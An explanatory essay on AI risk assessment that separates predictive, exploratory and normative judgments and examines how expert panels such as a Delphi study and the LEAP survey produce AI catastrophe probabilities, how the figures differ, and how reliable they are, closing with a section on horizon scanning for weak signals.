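# Keeping Predictive, Exploratory and Normative Judgments Separate in AI Risk Assessments

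## Three kinds of judgment in one risk assessment

An AI risk assessment is an organised attempt to describe the harms that artificial intelligence may cause, how likely and severe they are, and who would suffer them. Governments, AI companies and research groups write these assessments to help decide what to test, prepare for and forbid. They often also point to dangers that nobody can yet quantify, and say what someone ought to do. They can present these judgments as separate outputs, each with its own label and standard of evidence, or blend them into a merged assessment with a single score, ranking or narrative.

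Imagine a very short report on AI-assisted cyberattacks:

> There is a 30% probability that, before the end of 2028, attackers using AI will cut off electricity or water to at least 100,000 people for a day or more. Two security firms have found malware that uses a language model to rewrite its own code, which could be the start of attacks that current defences do not recognise. Developers must not release a model that gives attackers substantial help until an outside body has tested it.

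To support the probability, the author needs a count of past attacks, an estimate of how fast attackers are improving, and ideally a record of earlier forecasts that proved accurate. That evidence adds little support for the warning, which rests on two samples of malware and an account of what they might lead to. A reader could accept both the probability and the warning and still reject the demand, perhaps because a delay would also keep the model from the people who defend networks.

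Real documents combine the same kinds of judgment in even less space. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, gives the main goal of risk assessment as understanding the severity and likelihood of a potential harm. It adds that assessments serve to rank risks and to determine whether a risk crosses a threshold that demands action. Its example is a system that can substantially help malicious users carry out cyberattacks, which "may be considered an unacceptable risk". A tester can measure how much help the system gives, but measurement alone can't determine how much help is too much.

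### Definitions and where they come from

A *predictive judgment* is a claim about what will happen, or how probable it is, that later events can show to be accurate or not. An *exploratory judgment* is a claim that something could happen and deserves attention. It does not imply that the event is likely. A *normative judgment* is a claim about what is desirable or acceptable, or about who owes what.

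The division comes from futures studies, a field that grew out of military and industrial planning after the Second World War. In 1981 Roy Amara, a former president of the Institute for the Future, sorted the field's work into the study of probable, possible and preferable futures. *The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017) describes probable futures as those "likely to" happen and preferable futures as those that "should" happen. It divides possible futures into those that "could" happen on our present understanding of the world and those that "might" happen given knowledge that nobody has yet.

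These categories overlap. For Voros, every probable future is also possible, while a preferable future can be anything from the likeliest outcome to a very far-fetched one, depending on what people want. The same blackout can therefore appear in a forecast, a warning and a demand. The definitions above classify what someone claims about an event, not the event itself.

Amara and Salancik, in *Forecasting*, distinguish futures forecasting from scientific prediction by purpose, not rigour. A scientist wants to test a model of the world, while a futures researcher wants to suggest one good enough for people to make choices with. It would therefore also be a mistake to read exploratory work as careless forecasting.

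*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) keeps Amara's three categories but defines them by what the user of a study needs to know: what will happen, what can happen, or how a chosen target can be reached. It divides each category into two types. *The Field of Scenarios* (Goeminne and Mutombo) lists the six resulting questions, which are paraphrased here with invented examples about cyberattacks on hospitals.

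| Category | Type | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Forecast | What will happen if the most likely development unfolds? | How many hospitals will AI-assisted attacks close next year? |
| Predictive | What-if | What will happen if some specified event occurs? | How many will close if thieves steal a leading model? |
| Explorative | External | What can happen to factors outside our control? | What new forms of attack could appear? |
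| Explorative | Strategic | What can happen if we act in a certain way? | What could follow if regulators delay new models? |
| Normative | Preserving | How can we reach the target by adjusting the present situation? | How can hospitals halve closures with the systems they have? |
| Normative | Transforming | How can we reach the target when the present structure blocks the way? | How can they halve closures if those systems cannot be made safe? |

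The last two rows are not quite normative judgments as defined above. Asking how hospitals can halve closures takes the target as settled, and the normative judgment was the choice of that target. An answer, such as that better backups would halve closures, is a claim about means and could be false. Amara's "preferable" is closer to the sense needed here. The demand in the imagined report implies both a factual claim, that outside testing would reduce attacks, and a normative judgment, that the reduction is worth the delay.

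*The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios* (Hughes, 2011) reviewed 13 typologies of scenarios and found that the possible, the probable and the preferable were among the most common categories, though the field has not agreed on a single scheme. Whole studies seldom fit one category. Goeminne and Mutombo expect most real scenarios to be hybrids, and they describe the scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a mixture of all three. It therefore makes sense to apply the definitions to individual sentences rather than to whole documents.

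### What would show the statement to be wrong, and who may make it

A predictive judgment can be tested against what happens, provided its author has said what counts as the event and by when. Even then, a single outcome rarely shows that a probability was wrong. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of a large blackout by the end of 2028 is not proved wrong whether or not one occurs. Testing the forecaster requires many forecasts, because about 30% of the events given a 30% probability should occur. This match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies is called calibration. Anyone is entitled to make a forecast, and holding a title or office does not make it more accurate. The best reason to give one forecaster more weight than another is a better record on similar questions, where such a record exists.

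An exploratory judgment has to be checked by examining the path from the evidence to the outcome. Waiting to see what happens doesn't settle it, because even if self-rewriting malware has led to nothing by 2030, it may still have been true in 2026 that it could have. Kuusi, Cuhls and Steinmüller (2015), in *Quality Criteria for Scientific Futures Research*, report that many futurists call a future possible if it contradicts neither the laws of nature nor the limits of human behaviour, a test that excludes very little. They propose a stricter rule, under which a causal chain or storyline must connect the future to present evidence, even if that evidence is only a recent weak signal (an early, ambiguous sign of change). They call a future without such a link an "abstract possibility". Under this rule, the warning about malware fails if the two samples turn out to be a researcher's harmless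 demonstration, or if some step between them and an undetectable attack cannot occur. It also fails, for a different reason, if the outcome is too trivial to deserve attention. Anyone who can produce the evidence and the chain is entitled to raise the possibility, including a junior engineer or an outsider with no forecasting record.

No event refutes a normative judgment by itself. People argue against one by showing that it rests on a false factual premise, conflicts with something else its author accepts, or leaves out the interests of someone it affects. Philosophers disagree about whether values can be true or false, but an assessor can ask for reasons without settling that. Anyone may say that a risk is unacceptable, but only a legislature, a regulator acting within its powers, or a company's board in its own affairs can make that view binding. The people who would bear the harm have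 a claim to be heard. A malware specialist has authority on whether an attack would work, but that expertise gives the specialist no special say over how many blackouts a society should accept in return for better software.

### Harder sentences

The statement "If AI progress is rapid until 2030, there is a 40% probability of a major attack on a power grid" is a conditional forecast. Goeminne and Mutombo count such what-if statements as predictive, even though the forecaster need not think the condition likely. Events can test the forecast only if the condition comes true, so the forecaster has to define "rapid" as carefully as "major attack". Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to judge 24 AI risks over five years under two scenarios. In the business-as-usual scenario, organisations and governments add no further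 measures against AI risks. In the other, they adopt pragmatic mitigations. At most one of these scenarios will happen, so at least one set of estimates can never be tested. Policymakers would most like to know the gap between the two sets, which estimates what the mitigations achieve, but nobody will observe it directly. Voros (2001), in *A primer on Futures Studies, foresight and the use of scenarios*, lists among Amara's premises that present choices can influence the future. A government that acts on the business-as-usual estimates may remove the condition needed to test them.

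"In the worst case, attackers shut down a national grid for a month" sounds like a forecast, but a sentence like this is usually exploratory. OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, describes the custom of presenting "best", "middle" and "worst" cases and points out that each may have a low probability. The right way to challenge the sentence is to ask what steps would lead to the month-long shutdown. Taken literally, "worst" means that nothing worse could happen, which is almost never true, since a grid could also stay down for two months. Authors tend to mean the worst outcome they find plausible. If they have a minimum probability in mind, they should state it, and doing so makes the claim a prediction.

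"AI-assisted cyberattack is a priority risk." Here the kinds come already mixed. Saeri and colleagues cite the international risk-management standard ISO 31000, which advises ranking risks by impact weighted by likelihood. Suppose that one risk has a 10% probability of killing 1,000 people and another a 0.1% probability of killing 100,000. Each has an expected toll of 100 deaths:

0.10 × 1,000 = 0.001 × 100,000 = 100

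A larger, less likely disaster and a smaller, more likely one can have the same expected harm. Giving priority to the larger one because a society might not recover from it is a value judgment, and so is insisting on treating the two as equal. Kuusi and colleagues offer a similar calculation for organisations deciding what to aim for, in which expected desirability is multiplied by expected probability. Someone who sees only the product cannot tell which factor raised or lowered it. Two experts may both call cyberattacks a priority, one because they seem likely and the other because they seem intolerable. New evidence about likelihood ought to change only the first expert's mind. A reader can test such a claim by asking its author for the probability, the severity and the weights. If the author cannot supply them, the claim is an overall impression, which may be useful but which nobody else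 can check.

The verb in "Developers must act" makes the statement normative, but it also depends heavily on facts. Saeri and colleagues define responsibility along three dimensions: capability (who can address a risk), obligation (who should), and causal influence (whose failure to act lets the harm happen). Evidence can test claims about capability and causal influence, but not claims about obligation, or at least not in the same way. A high rating for responsibility could therefore come from an expert who thinks only developers can fix the problem, or from one who thinks they owe it to the public to fix it whether or not others could. "Must" can also be instrumental: developers must act *if* attacks are to fall. This is again a claim about means, and someone with no view about duty could make it.

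### A method is not a question

Readers often infer the kind of judgment from the name of the method. For example, they may take the result of an expert survey to be a forecast. Four methods come up repeatedly in AI risk assessment.

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining experts' judgments, often as probabilities. Its organisers set the wording of the questions, choose the experts and decide how to combine the answers. They use it mostly when there is too little data for a statistical estimate.

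A Delphi study is an anonymous expert survey in several rounds. Participants give ratings and reasons, see the others' answers, and may then revise their own. Hughes recounts that researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation set up to advise the US Air Force, developed the method to make group estimates more reliable where precise information was missing.

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of change that may matter later. Scanners read widely in research, news, patents or incident reports and pass on what looks new. In Voros's scheme of foresight work, scanning gathers the information for later forecasting and scenario-building.

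Scenarios are harder to define. Herman Kahn brought the term from film into policy work, and he and Anthony Wiener defined scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that focus attention on causes and decision points. Others use the word for a description of an end state or a simple projection of trends. *An updated scenario typology* (van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues, 2003) argues that the typologies of its time no longer captured the variety of scenarios.

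Each of these methods can be used for more than one kind of judgment. Kuusi and colleagues note that experts use Delphi studies to evaluate both how probable and how preferable a future is. The survey by Saeri and colleagues was a three-round Delphi in which the same panel gave probabilities of catastrophe and rated who is responsible for preventing it. A scanning team can also ask a panel to score each signal for novelty and importance, then keep the signals with the highest scores. The experts agree on the resulting list without predicting that anything on it will happen.

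A description of "expert consensus" is incomplete unless it says what question the experts were answering. Agreement on a probability is a prediction, and it may be a poor one. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise expert belief and are not calibrated frequencies. Agreement that a signal deserves attention is advice on where to look. Agreement that developers should bear the cost of safety reflects the panel's values, and a different panel, such as one made up of hospital patients, might agree just as firmly on something else. The value of convergence over several rounds also depends on the kind of judgment. A forecaster who moves towards the group after reading a good argument has probably learned something about the world. A panellist who moves towards the group on a question of fairness may have been persuaded or may simply have deferred, and the final average doesn't show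 which.

### Three meanings of "separate"

People who want the three kinds of judgment kept separate may mean different things. One proposal is separate elicitation, in which assessors ask the questions one at a time, in different words and possibly of different people, so that an expert's hopes and fears about an outcome are less likely to affect the probability they give. Another is separate reporting, in which the forecast, the warnings and the value judgments each appear under their own heading, however they were gathered. The most demanding is separate institutions, in which one body forecasts, perhaps another scans for possible risks, and a third with some public mandate decides what is acceptable.

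Judgments can be separated by question, by section of the report, or by institution, and any of these separations can exist without the others. A research team can ask about likelihood and severity in separate questions and then publish only a ranking. A single agency can make all the judgments and still report them in three separate chapters. Two independent bodies can each publish a merged list of priorities. The separations also require different resources, from a little extra space in the report to a new public authority.

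The case for keeping the judgments apart has to be made separately for elicitation, reporting and institutions, because arguments about one do not carry over to the others. For example, it is disputed whether any expert can keep values entirely out of a forecast. If none can, that counts against relying on separate elicitation to produce a value-free number. It does not obviously count against printing the forecast and the demand under different headings, and it might even be a reason to do so, since readers could then see whose values to look for.

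## Expert forecasts of AI harm and how far to trust them

Nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe from a record of past ones, so the figures in AI risk assessments come mostly from panels of experts. Two studies published in 2026 used large panels. In one, experts gave an average probability of 21.5% that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm by 2030. In the other, the median expert gave a probability of 0.3% for a global catastrophe caused by AI by the same year. Much of this gap, a factor of about 70, probably comes from differences in what the organisers asked, whom they asked and how they combined the answers.

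### How a panel arrives at a number

Organisers start by writing a question that events can settle, and small details of wording can decide the result. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models made by the AI company Anthropic. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), this did not count because the models had already been released. It would have counted if the question had asked only whether a government would step in.

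The phrasing of a question also affects the estimates people give. When researchers surveyed the public alongside a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction was 5% under one phrasing and 1 in 15 million under another. Experts' estimates presumably vary less with phrasing, though few experts have much practice with very small probabilities either.

The organisers then choose the experts and the form of the answer. Some ask for a single probability. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, each expert instead spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who puts 10 points on negligible, 25 on minor, 35 on substantial, 20 on severe and 10 on catastrophic is giving catastrophe a 10% probability. This format suits experts who are sure harm will occur but unsure how bad it will be.

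A Delphi study then repeats the exercise. Before the later rounds, Saeri and colleagues showed participants charts of the panel's answers, along with anonymous comments and summaries of those comments. The form for each new round already contained the participant's own earlier answers, which saved time but made it easiest to leave a number unchanged.

Finally, the organisers combine the answers, and the rule they choose can matter as much as anything the experts believe. Imagine a panel of ten in which eight members give a 1% probability of catastrophe and the other two are more worried:

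| What the two worried experts say | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8% | 1% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 10.8% | 1% | 2.2% |
| 90% | 18.8% | 1% | 2.5% |

The mean is the sum of the ten answers divided by ten, so two extreme answers can change it a lot. The median is the midpoint of the ranked answers, so it stays the same however extreme those two are. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the answers, which reduces the effect of high values but gives zero if anyone answers zero.

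None of these rules is correct for every purpose. The mean makes sense for someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, which gives a one-in-five chance that the worried pair are right. The median better reflects what a typical expert thinks. In the middle row, though, a reader who sees only "10.8%" or only "1%" could not tell that the panel had split into two camps. Publishing the full spread of answers avoids this problem and takes almost no extra work.

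The choice of average also changes the results of real panels, on a smaller scale. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, published four probabilities for a third world war: 10%, 10%, 40% and 12%. The group reported their geometric mean, 15%. The ordinary mean was 18% and the median 11%.

Another approach is to give some experts more weight than others. The mathematician Roger Cooke set out the best-known version in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Organisers add test questions whose answers they know but the experts do not. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which the true answer should fall below 5%, 50% and 95% of the time. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true answer below the low value, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above the high value. Suppose an overconfident expert's counts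 are six, four, four and six. By Cooke's formula, a well-calibrated expert would do that badly by chance less than once in 100,000 tries, so the overconfident expert would normally get no weight. Experts who pass get a weight equal to their calibration score multiplied by a score for how narrow their ranges are, because anyone can capture the true answers by giving very wide ranges.

The method requires test questions that resemble the real one. An engineer can test a reactor specialist on component failures, but it is much less clear what would test someone's judgment about AI killing a million people. The two 2026 panels used simpler rules. Saeri and colleagues reported means for their catastrophe probabilities, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported mostly medians.

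### Eighteen risks at 10% or more

Saeri and colleagues, based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, ran their three rounds in September, October and November 2025. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. Each person gave probabilities only for the risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

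The experts judged harm up to September 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale harm to something like democracy or privacy. This severity scale itself involves value judgments. In the business-as-usual scenario, where nobody adds new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had a mean probability of catastrophe of at least 10%. With pragmatic mitigations, five remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

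| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

The intervals show roughly how far the mean might have moved if the researchers had drawn a different group of similar experts. They don't measure whether the profession as a whole is too worried or too relaxed.

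It is also tempting to add the risks up. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% probability and were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

Saeri and colleagues warn against this. They never asked for the joint probability, and they expect catastrophes to be correlated. The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so adding the two would count the same deaths twice.

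The drop between the two scenarios also calls for some caution. The mitigation scenario was little more than a statement that organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The researchers kept it short to avoid anchoring people on details, and they accept that experts may have pictured quite different policies. They also can't tell whether the largest risks fell furthest because safeguards would work best against them or because large numbers have more room to fall.

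Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because rating 24 technical risks takes knowledge that generalist forecasters lack. They acknowledge that this choice may have made the forecasts less well calibrated, which is another reason to read the figures as beliefs rather than frequencies. They also report that the experts disagreed most about how much probability to put on catastrophe. A minority can most easily shift the mean of those estimates, so a median next to each figure would have helped. The data are public, so readers can check whether 21.5% reflects broad concern or a few very worried people.

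### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey it monthly for three years. The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters, generalists who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, answer the same questions. So do 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the institute reweights to represent the US population.

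The ninth survey, or wave, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In one question, respondents estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and next most often from military systems.

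The institute's summary adds that experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance of such an event by 2031. That figure is almost certainly conditional on the event happening at all, though read alone it sounds like a 25% chance of a major AI disaster within about five years. The summary's previous sentence gives even odds of the event by 2035, explicitly assuming that the event occurs. The previous wave of the survey used the same two-step format. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains that panellists first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and then said when this would happen if it did.

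The arithmetic points the same way. Even odds by 2035, given a 62% chance that the event happens at all, come to about 31%. If the 25% for 2031 were unconditional, experts would be packing 25 points of risk into the first five years and only six into the next four. That would be an odd view for people who expect AI to become more capable. On the conditional reading, the chance of a major event by 2031 is roughly

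0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 16%

for experts and 0.70 × 0.25 ≈ 18% for superforecasters. These are approximations, because the product of two medians need not equal the median of each person's own product.

LEAP also asked about a far larger disaster, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median forecast differed between a scenario of slow AI progress up to 2030, in which AI is a capable assistant, and one of rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the overall estimates, which assume neither scenario.

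| AI-caused global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute says rapid progress multiplies the risk roughly fivefold. That holds for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is more than twelve. Panellists wrote that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt, which is a plausible mechanism. But some of the difference could have other causes, such as fiercer competition between states, which may accompany fast progress. The gap therefore does not show how much risk a government would remove by slowing AI down.

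The experts behind each median disagree a good deal. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analysed the first three waves and found that about half the total variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Someone who consulted only one well-informed expert, and fully accounted for that expert's uncertainty, would therefore still miss about half the variation.

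### Why the two panels' numbers differ

Putting the near-term figures together makes the puzzle sharper.

| Source | Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities, business as usual | September 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2031 | About 16% (derived from medians) |
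| Forecasting Research Institute | AI kills more than 10% of the world's population | 2030 | 0.3% (median) |

Different thresholds explain much of the gap between the top and bottom rows. Ten per cent of the world's population is over 800 million people, while the Delphi study's threshold required only a million deaths, or none if the financial damage was large enough. Saeri and colleagues make this point when comparing their results with forecasting tournaments that used the stricter definition and produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

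Different thresholds cannot explain the gap between the top two rows. Any single AI-driven event that killed a million people or cost more than $100 billion would also count as a major event for LEAP, where 50 deaths are enough. A person answering both questions should therefore give LEAP's event at least as high a probability. Yet the Delphi panel gave the higher probability, even though its figure covers just one of 24 risks and has a slightly earlier deadline.

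One likely reason for the gap is that the Delphi study counted harm that builds up without a single major event. A panellist who rated discrimination, for example, reasoned from annual losses spread across recruitment, insurance and loans. Such losses could pass $100 billion without any incident that would count in LEAP's forecast, and the same is true of a slow loss of privacy or democratic norms. The Delphi study's business-as-usual scenario also rules out new safeguards, while LEAP's experts could allow for them when estimating the chance of a major event. With mitigations in place, the Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities drops to 12%, below LEAP's 16%. The choice of average probably also widens the gap, since a minority of high estimates raises a mean without moving the median.

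Survey results also depend on who answers. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 experts by email or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. Saeri and colleagues accept that volunteers for a survey about AI risk may worry more than their peers, and that people may be especially concerned about the risks they study. Differences between groups can be large. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6% and superforecasters put it at 1%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. But there is no standard correction for these differences. In LEAP's early waves, superforecasters and experts mostly agreed about AI progress, and superforecasters were more pessimistic about the chance of a major harm event.

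Nobody knows how much each of these factors contributes, because nobody has asked both panels both sets of questions, though doing so would be fairly cheap. Until someone does, readers should not treat 21.5% and 0.3% as competing estimates of the same thing, and should be wary of any report that quotes either figure without its threshold, deadline and scenario.

### When a share of votes becomes a probability

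Researchers can also misstate the question that forecasters answered. In its first LEAP report, the institute stated that experts gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. But the institute had asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best match for reality.

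Readers of *Introducing LEAP* noticed two problems. A scenario can be the best of three matches without having come true, so the report should have kept the words "best match". The more serious problem is that an expected share of votes is not a probability. A candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of victory. Similarly, a panellist could be nearly certain that progress will be moderate and give rapid progress a probability of 5%, but still answer "23%" because they expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

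The institute corrected the report and the announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. An automatically generated summary on the same page still described the figure as a 23% chance.

Asking about other people's future opinions makes sense because no official statistic measures "rapid progress", and a later vote gives the question a definite answer. The wave on artificial general intelligence kept that advantage and avoided the confusion by asking how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree. The median answer of 80% is a real probability, but it is the probability of a vote's outcome and shouldn't be quoted as the chance that such a system will exist.

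### What forecasters got right and wrong

The most useful evidence on whether these forecasts are accurate comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast threats including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and tried to persuade one another. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025.

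The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of tournament participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. The median of many forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which is a strong argument for using panels rather than individual forecasters.

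However, simple rules did surprisingly well. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend, and even the combined forecasts did not clearly beat the trend rule. The institute points out that many questions involved slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur, which favour simple rules. Results on such questions are weaker evidence of how well people would predict a sudden break, such as a catastrophe.

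Every group underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on three tests of AI systems and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions across many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
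| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Experts predicted faster technological change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. They were closer to the truth in AI but further from it in climate technology, where progress fell short of both groups' forecasts. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. The experts may have understood AI better, but their better AI results could instead reflect a general tendency to expect fast progress. The four AI results are also not independent tests, because a forecaster who underestimated language models in general would have missed most of them.

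More recent results are mixed. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. When LEAP's eighth wave opened in April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a new model. But the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its survey's combined forecast for 2025 was about right on AI benchmarks and too low on revenue.

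Forecasters who underestimate AI progress don't necessarily underestimate harm, because faster progress could bring harm sooner but could also bring better defences or an earlier political reaction. Tournament participants who had been more accurate on the 38 resolved questions did not hold systematically higher or lower views about long-term risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. Giving more weight to the forecasters with the best short-term records, using something like Cooke's weights, would therefore do little to settle whether the high or the low estimates of catastrophe are right.

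### Too unreliable for policy?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case against using such numbers. It considers three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count how often similar events have happened, as a car insurer does, but no past events resemble human extinction caused by AI. The second is to calculate from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with the path of an asteroid, but no such theory of AI and society exists. The third is subjective judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that putting a number on a guess does not make it more rigorous. They add that governments owe citizens reasons for burdensome restrictions, and that a sceptical citizen need not accept a forecaster's hunch as one.

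Forecasting can be useful in general, which is compatible with their argument. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions on four forecasting platforms, in which probabilities generally matched how often events occurred. The analysis also found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Even good calibration on elections or sports would be weak evidence that forecasts of an unprecedented event are reliable.

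Rare events make the problem worse because it takes many cases to detect an error in a small probability. Suppose a forecaster habitually gives 1% to events whose true probability is 0.1%. Even if 300 independent events each really had a 1% probability, there would be about a 5% chance that none occurred, so 300 cases without an occurrence would only begin to show that the forecasts were too high. Nobody will ever have 300 comparable cases of possible AI catastrophe to check.

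AI systems have come close to matching professional forecasters, but nobody can check their catastrophe forecasts against outcomes, which is the same obstacle human forecasters face. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by a margin too small to be statistically significant. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argues that researchers still need to learn how well this skill carries over to less conventional questions, such as conditional forecasts. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing catastrophe forecasts from four leading models. The models' median forecast for an AI-caused global catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, higher than the human experts' figures at every date. Individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5%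 to 7.5%.

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor make their best case when they accept nearly all of this and ask what a government should do instead. A regulator that declines to act because the probabilities are unreliable has still made a choice, and that choice is reasonable only if the risk is low enough. If the regulator refuses to write down a number, it still assumes the risk is that low, but the assumption is harder to challenge. The important question is whether its decision would change across the range of credible estimates.

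Take a testing requirement that costs $100 million and would cut the probability of a $100 billion disaster by a tenth. Counting money alone, it pays for itself when the probability of the disaster is above 1%:

p × 0.1 × $100 billion > $100 million, so p > 1%

The regulator does not need to know which estimate is right if credible ones run from 5% to 20%, but if they run from 0.1% to 20%, the forecasts can't settle the matter, and the regulator has to look for better evidence or for measures that make sense whether the risk is high or low. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept much of this. They favour policies that help even if the risk turns out to be negligible, and they object mainly to restricting AI development on the basis of such estimates. Their point about what governments owe citizens is a normative judgment, so better forecasting would not answer it.

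The reply works for rough comparisons but much less well for fine ones. LEAP seems to show that experts think rapid AI progress makes catastrophe several times more likely, and that finding would hold even with fairly large errors in the underlying numbers. The Delphi study's 10% line is more sensitive to such errors. Saeri and colleagues call it a descriptive reference level and warn that small changes to the definitions of harm could move individual risks across it. Yet they also argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and they call for urgent action on that basis. The five risks that stay above the line after mitigation have probabilities of 11% or 12%. A slightly different panel, or using the median instead of the mean, could have put some of them below it.

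## Weak signals and horizon scanning

Forecasters can only answer questions that someone has thought to ask. The panels that estimated the probability of AI catastrophe considered risks and events that the organisers had listed beforehand, so they gave no probability for a danger missing from the list. Horizon scanners try to find such dangers while the evidence is still thin.

The management theorist Igor Ansoff made the case for this kind of search after the oil crisis of 1973. When events took large companies by surprise in the 1950s, commentators blamed a lack of modern forecasting and planning systems. But Ansoff pointed out in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975) that most of the firms surprised by the oil crisis had such systems. The systems mostly extrapolated past growth, so they were poorly suited to predicting an embargo.

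### Responding before the facts are in

Ansoff sorted what managers know about a coming change into five levels, which Mankelwicz and Kitahara describe in *Numbers, quantification, and the amplification of weak strategic signals*. The right-hand column below illustrates each level with an invented power company.

| Level | What the managers know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some threat or opportunity exists | Attackers seem to be trying something new |
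| 2 | Where it comes from | Some malware uses a language model to rewrite its own code |
| 3 | Roughly what it will do, how much and when | It will get past the company's virus scanners within two years |
| 4 | What they could do about it | The company could isolate its control systems |
| 5 | How that would turn out | Isolation would prevent most shutdowns |

A weak signal is one at level 1 or 2, while anyone estimating the probability of a blackout needs something closer to level 3.

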